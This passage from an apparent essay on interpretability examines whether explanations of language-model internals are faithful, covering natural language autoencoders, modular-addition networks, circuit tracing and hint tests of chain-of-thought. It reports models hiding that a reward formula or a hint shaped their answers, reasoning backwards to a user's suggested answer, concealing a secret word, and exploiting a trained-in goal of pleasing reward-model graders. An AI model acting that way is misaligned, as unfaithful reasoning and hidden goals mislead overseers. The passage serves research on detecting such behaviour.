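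The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so Δ may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids that problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't refer to odd numbers, so it must have affected something before the choice of answer. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

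### Identifying a state without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld object to treating reconstruction as a test of whether a description explains anything. Their argument has three premises:

1. To score well, a description only has to let the reconstructor find the right activation.
2. A description can do this without a true account of what the activation does in the model.
3. Wording earns credit for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the wording is true.

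A high score therefore supports the part of a description that identifies the state, but it doesn't test what the description says about the state's role.

The first premise restates the loss, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves write that nothing in the loss requires a description to relate meaningfully to the activation. For the second premise, Šekrst and Geld compare the description to a witness's account in a police line-up, which may be good enough to pick out the suspect even if it contains nothing true about what the suspect did that night. Zhang and Turner's second autoencoder is close to a real example, although the judge in that study assessed claims about the text, not about the state's role.

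The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the paper's main example illustrates. The example describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the state, and the second half gives its role. Šekrst and Geld argue that deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstruction.

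This is a thought experiment, and the social-class version would probably do worse than they suggest. The reconstructor is a language model, so words about social class would likely pull the reconstruction towards that subject and away from apologies. The score would then fall, and the test would have rejected a false role, even if only because the subject was wrong. A false description closer to the truth makes their point better. "The model is deciding to apologise for its own mistake" fits "sorry" and "unfortunately" as naturally as the original does, and might well score the same. But the two descriptions predict different results if someone suppressed the state. If the false one were right, the model would stop apologising for errors but still give bad news as gently as before.

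Reconstruction can therefore screen out roles that belong to another subject, but it is much worse at choosing between roles that share a vocabulary. Denamganaï points out that the training loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never compares a true account with a false rival, so training does not reward the verbalizer for including the detail that would rule the rival out.

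Safety researchers often care about the difference between such similar interpretations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and found that, in every case, the descriptions mentioned evaluation less often or no more often than before. We would expect this if the state were the model's belief that it is being tested, but, as Šekrst and Geld point out, we would also expect it if the state only reflected that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark.

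The two sides also interpret the deletion experiment differently. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as a sign that the reconstructor partly distinguishes true from false. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims near the subject also mattered more than distant ones, as one would expect if only closeness counted. They are right that closeness explains the whole pattern, but if true claims tend to be the closest, the score is still some evidence of truth, just as a student's keywords are some evidence of understanding. Neither side has a result for claims about a state's role, because every claim in that experiment was about the text.

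#### The reply from the editing experiments

A defender of the method can cite the edits. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's behaviour in the direction the new wording implied. Words about a state's role evidently affect the reconstruction, so they must also affect the score.

Šekrst and Geld accept the result but deny that it supports the score. On their account, the new word directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The researchers tested separately whether the state plays the role the word suggests, by altering the model and observing its output. A word that led to the same region but misdescribed it would have produced an equally good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld also say that the model may have responded to the added numbers as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. In that case the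 state influences the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about the reward.

This answer seems correct about the score. It also usefully concedes that the reconstructor can be used to set up a more independent test with little effort. Šekrst and Geld propose making that test routine. A researcher would edit the clause about a state's role and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, the researcher would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

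A successful edit doesn't prove that the original description was true, because adding a strong "mouse" direction might make the model mention mice whether or not it had been planning a rabbit. Running the same edit at tokens where the description mentions no plan would help show whether the edit's success depends on the model having one.

### Better reconstruction, less useful descriptions

The objection would matter less in practice if reconstruction and usefulness always rose together. Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original method, tracked both while training twelve autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. They repeatedly tested whether another model could use the descriptions to answer questions with known answers. Every score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds. Some kept rising after that, including how often the descriptions revealed a secret word that a model had learned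 to conceal.

Two other measures fell while reconstruction kept improving. One was how often the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had answered without written working. The other was how well they indicated when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions have limited room, and that further training replaces such information with whatever improves reconstruction more. Anyone who used the FVE to decide when to stop training would have ended up with a worse tool for both tasks.

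The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy directly. For 50 extra rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and its likely continuations, and the verbalizer gained reward for true claims and lost it for false ones. False claims became substantially less common. The only notable drawback was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts they had added to the model's activations.

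Applying the same kind of supervision throughout training worked less well because the verbalizer learned to be vague. For an announcement about Korean classes that mentioned Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder invented references to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one produced "likely university setting", which is more accurate but not very informative.

Even the successful version does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. The judge was told neither to reward nor to penalise claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The extra reward improves the part of the description that people could already verify.

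#### Predicting the effect of an edit

An account of a state's role should help someone predict what the model will do when its input changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the unexpected behaviours they had collected, such as Gemma's mistake about the range of `randomNum`. Given a conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It had either the conversation alone or also an interpretability tool, which it could call up to five times. When the tool was the autoencoder, each call returned descriptions of the activations for up to 32 tokens.

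Neither the autoencoder nor two other tools that read activations improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another AI agent spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings to make each tool more useful. The tools corrected some predictions but made others wrong, which offset the gains.

The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. For `randomNum`, a comparable description would mention parameter names and a numerical range without indicating that the names had led the model to get the range wrong.

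Bazzani and Mossing suggest, more charitably, that an activation may contain little information about how the model would have behaved on a different prompt, in which case even a perfect description of it would not help. The same kinds of tool helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as Anthropic's hidden-motivation test. Behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may leave a clearer trace in the activations than an ordinary mistake does.

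## Same behaviour, different mechanism

Two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. Each of these functions sorts a list of whole numbers:

```python
def pick_smallest(x):
    rest, result = list(x), []
    while rest:
        smallest = min(rest)
        rest.remove(smallest)
        result.append(smallest)
    return result

def insert_in_place(x):
    result = []
    for item in x:
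        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] < item:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, item)
    return result
```

Given [3, 1, 2], both functions return [1, 2, 3]. But `pick_smallest` puts 1 into `result` first because 1 is the smallest number, while `insert_in_place` puts 3 in first because 3 comes first in the list.

Suppose a student studies `insert_in_place` and writes that it repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of a new list. The student has described a different algorithm, but code written from this answer will pass any test that compares sorted lists, and could even be proved equivalent to the original. Teachers who grade this way accept that, because they don't mind which approach the generated code takes. The same mistake would make an account of a neural network unfaithful in the causal sense, and no comparison of outputs would reveal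 it.

### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known example in real networks involves modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers this way, wrapping around at 59 instead of 12. Many of the networks reached perfect accuracy, but the researchers concluded that different networks used different algorithms.

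Both main algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm then adds their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints are all on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

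This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, even though their sums are 8 and 10. The pizza network compensated by combining several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers left it with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart partly by looking at scores. Before answering, a network gives a score to every candidate answer c. If a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores should be proportional to

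clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, so a pizza network should score the right answer less far above the others for those pairs. When the researchers isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula explained about 75%.

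They also calculated how a small change to each input's representation would affect the score. The pizza algorithm treats both inputs alike by taking their midpoint, so the two effects should match. The effects should generally differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies the inputs. The average similarity between the effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in a clock network.

The two kinds of network give the same answers but differ in how strongly they favour them, so a regeneration test that compared scores would detect a difference that a test of answers would miss. Anyone could compare the scores without looking inside the networks. Such a comparison isn't always possible, because some programs, such as the two sorting functions, return only the answer.

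#### A dispute about what counts as different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the networks use different algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and examined neurons in groups instead of one at a time. In both networks, these groups arranged the pairs of inputs in nearly the same flat disc, as expected under the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

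*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had earlier made the weaker claim that clock and pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. Similarly, two programs can search a road network in the same order but store the places still to visit differently.

The clock and pizza networks are therefore a less certain example of different mechanisms than they seemed in 2023. The sorting functions already prove the logical point without them. But researchers can inspect these tiny networks completely and still disagree about whether two of them work the same way, which shows that "the same mechanism" means little until someone chooses a level of detail.

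Networks that use the same algorithm can also differ in ways that matter. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks that all used the same circle-based algorithm for modular addition. In the first layer, one training method spread the work over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons, and another over about 254. Their accuracy on new pairs was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%. The networks that used more neurons coped better when the researchers deleted some at random, while those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast. A correct account of the algorithm would not have let a reader predict either result.

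### Correct steps that lead to wrong answers

A program that does well on tests can still contain a fault that is obvious once someone reads it. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies small transformers designed to be converted into Python after training. One had to replace each number in a list with its count, so [1, 5, 1, 2] should become [2, 1, 2, 1].

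The program got every sampled test right, but when given seven 4s, it returned a row of sixes. The code showed that it had counted the 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had required seven.

To see how rare such errors were, Lee and colleagues ran another model with the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs. It got 42 wrong, all of them containing a number that occurred six or seven times. They then added training examples with these larger counts, and all five retrained models answered every input correctly.

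"Counts how often each number occurs" correctly describes the step that does the counting, and code written from it would match the program on every sampled test. The fault lies in how the program uses the count. In another task, the program had to list the numbers in order of how often they occur. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] it returned [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. One particular count of the 4s was correct, but in the scoring for second place it took 8.584 points from 3 and only 1.445 from 4. Without that count, 3 would have narrowly beaten 4, by 15.894 points to 15.797.

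Even readable code may be too long to understand as a whole. The ranking programs are each more than 2,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues explained particular mistakes but did not recover the full algorithm.

### Replacing Texas with California

If comparing outputs can't settle how a system works, a researcher can change something partway through a run and see what happens. Suppose both sorting functions are run on [3, 1, 2] and paused after each has put one number into `result`, and that number is changed to 9. `pick_smallest` then returns [9, 2, 3], because it never reads the numbers already in `result`. `insert_in_place` returns [1, 2, 9], because it compares each new number with those already there. The student's description predicts [9, 2, 3] for both, so the intervention shows that it is wrong about `insert_in_place`.

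Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. The model correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Either would give the same answer. The researchers took four steps to find out which the model had done.

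1. They traced which internal features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These, together with features for "capital", favoured "Austin". This suggested that the model had taken two steps.
2. They suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else.
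3. They repeated the tracing with Oakland in place of Dallas, which showed them which features represent California.
4. They returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered Sacramento.

If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state from Texas to California should not have made it answer Sacramento. But the swap alone leaves the same doubt as the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", because a strong enough push towards California might produce Sacramento anyway. The suppression tests reduce that doubt by showing that the Texas features depended on the Dallas ones.

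The tracing also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The explanation "It worked out the state and then the capital" is true but incomplete.

### Limits of intervention

This kind of evidence is hard to get. Someone has to sort and label the features for each prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

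The method also traces features in a "replacement model" instead of the original. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that this model swaps some of the original's components for others that are easier to interpret. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and uses its attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that researchers judge such a substitute by how well its outputs match the original's. This is also a regeneration test, so the substitute could match well and still work differently inside. The Dallas experiment partly avoids this problem because the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. If the features had misrepresented how Claude works, changing them would probably not have had the predicted effect. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes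 in Claude's answers. The way the intervention works guarantees that some of their checks on internal features will agree with the traced connections.

Another difficulty is that more than one causal account may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

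The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 parts of it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms using interventions similar to the Texas swap. They changed a state in the network and the matching step in the algorithm, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons.

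These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Still, both algorithms passed a test that many researchers would accept as proof of either. Slightly larger networks allowed far more explanations, while networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer. A language model uses the same neurons for a vast number of things, which might reduce the number of possible explanations, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to find out.

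### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test some causal claims by changing the prompt, without examining the model's internals. They have a model reason in writing about a question, then ask the same question with a hint added. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, adds a sentence in which the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

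The details affect how much a switch proves. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model first answers correctly, and adds a hint towards a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to arrive at the suggested answer by luck. The score is

hint acknowledgment = (switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

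If 100 answers switch and the reasoning admits the hint's influence in 15 of them, the score is 15%. *Two Regimes* instead gives the right answer as a hint to models that had been wrong. Such a model might use the hint and then find a sound argument for the answer, so failing to mention the hint is weaker evidence against its explanation.

A single switch can also happen by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) therefore puts each question to two small models 500 times with each hint and 500 times without any, and to a third model 200 times. Researchers can then compare how often each answer occurs.

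In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed a hint in well under 20% of the cases where they used one. Rewarding them for correct answers raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) still cites the figure of less than 20%, and adds that reasoning models are more faithful than others but far from perfect. The figure comes from models that are now more than a year old.

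It also may not apply to harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A hint lets the model skip that reasoning, so these tests may examine written reasoning where it is least faithful.

Leaving out a hint doesn't prove the stated steps are false. Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence in one case where a user suggested an answer to a maths problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion and chose steps that would lead to it. When the researchers varied the suggestion, the reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. When the problem only required the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8, whatever the user suggested.

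Hint tests have two other weaknesses. Mayne and colleagues argue that the tests will stop working as models improve, because researchers have nothing to measure when a model ignores bad hints. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the researcher plants the cue and knows what change to look for. Someone investigating a surprising answer in ordinary use has neither advantage.

### The predictive and causal views

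How much these experiments matter depends on whether one takes the predictive view of faithfulness, which normalized simulatability gain implements, or the causal view, which requires an explanation to describe correctly what produced the output.

The predictive view has good arguments in its favour. People mostly want explanations so that they know what to expect, and anyone can check a prediction. If two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, it is hard to say what a user would lose by believing the wrong one. Méloux and colleagues note that two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists use both. If incompatible causal accounts can fit even a network of six neurons, a language model may not have one true account.

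One argument for the causal view is that an explanation of a decision is a claim about what caused that decision. When a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's income as the reason, the explanation is false if the postcode made the difference, even if income predicts most of the model's other decisions. Knowing the causes also helps people see what they could change. And an account that matches a model's behaviour in the conditions tested may not match it in others.

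#### An accurate forecast from a false story

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The explanation that Hans could do arithmetic predicted his answers very well. In 1911 Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture.

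On the causal view, the arithmetic story was false from the start. A defender of the predictive view can say that the early tests were too narrow. Once the tests include questioners who don't know the answer, the story makes bad predictions and fails by the predictive standard too. This is a good reply, and it works for many false stories about models, provided someone thinks of the right test.

It doesn't work for the sorting functions, because they return the same output for every list. A defender of the predictive view could accept that the student's description of `insert_in_place` is perfectly faithful, which sounds odd but does no harm to anyone who only wants sorted lists. Or the defender could say that a good explanation must also predict what happens when someone changes `result` halfway through. The description fails that test, but adding the test brings the predictive view very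 close to the causal one.

#### A true story that predicts nothing

Suppose a model assesses a patient's risk of heart disease and correctly explains that age affected its answer. The explanation doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, so it would be little help in predicting the model's answer for a patient ten years younger, and its predictive score would be close to zero.

The causal view accepts this vague explanation, which seems too generous, since it would also accept "The network's weights produced the answer", which is true but useless. So the causal view needs some requirement about detail. An obvious way to measure detail is by how many possible outcomes an explanation rules out, but that would make prediction part of the test again. The vague explanation is still of some use, because it gives an investigator a reason to vary the patient's age and see what happens, which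 a confident false explanation about cholesterol would not.

### What different uses require

The predictive standard is enough for anticipating ordinary behaviour. A hospital that wants to know how a model will assess next month's patients can use any account that has predicted the model's answers about similar patients, even if the account is false. The hospital has to keep checking the predictions, because a false account may stop predicting correctly when the patients change.

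Finding the cause of an error takes more than predicting it. "It returns six when a number occurs seven times" predicts one of the counting program's mistakes perfectly but doesn't show how to fix it. Lee and colleagues knew what to add to the training data because they had found the missing answer. The cause can also be outside the network. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model invented a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing. The instructions required it to reply with no other text, and when the researchers removed that rule, the model pointed out the missing file. This identifies a cause and is enough to prevent the error, but it doesn't explain how the rule had its effect inside the model.

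Knowing the cause of a model's behaviour matters most for predicting how it will act in untested conditions. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic researchers had given a hidden goal. The model had been trained on texts about supposed biases in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and had then learned to exploit some of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. About 85% of the time, it also ended its poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, which nobody had trained it to do. The texts had listed a preference for such verses among the graders' supposed biases. Someone who knew only the habits it had learned in training would have had no reason to expect the verse, but the explanation that the model was trying to please its graders would have predicted it.

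In support of that account, the researchers found that suppressing features related to the biases lowered the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

The same model also shows that a causal account can be right about one case but incomplete in another. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Features related to the biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking, apparently because training had also made the model habitually add chocolate to any recipe. An investigator who had studied only the poems would have found the goal but not this habit.
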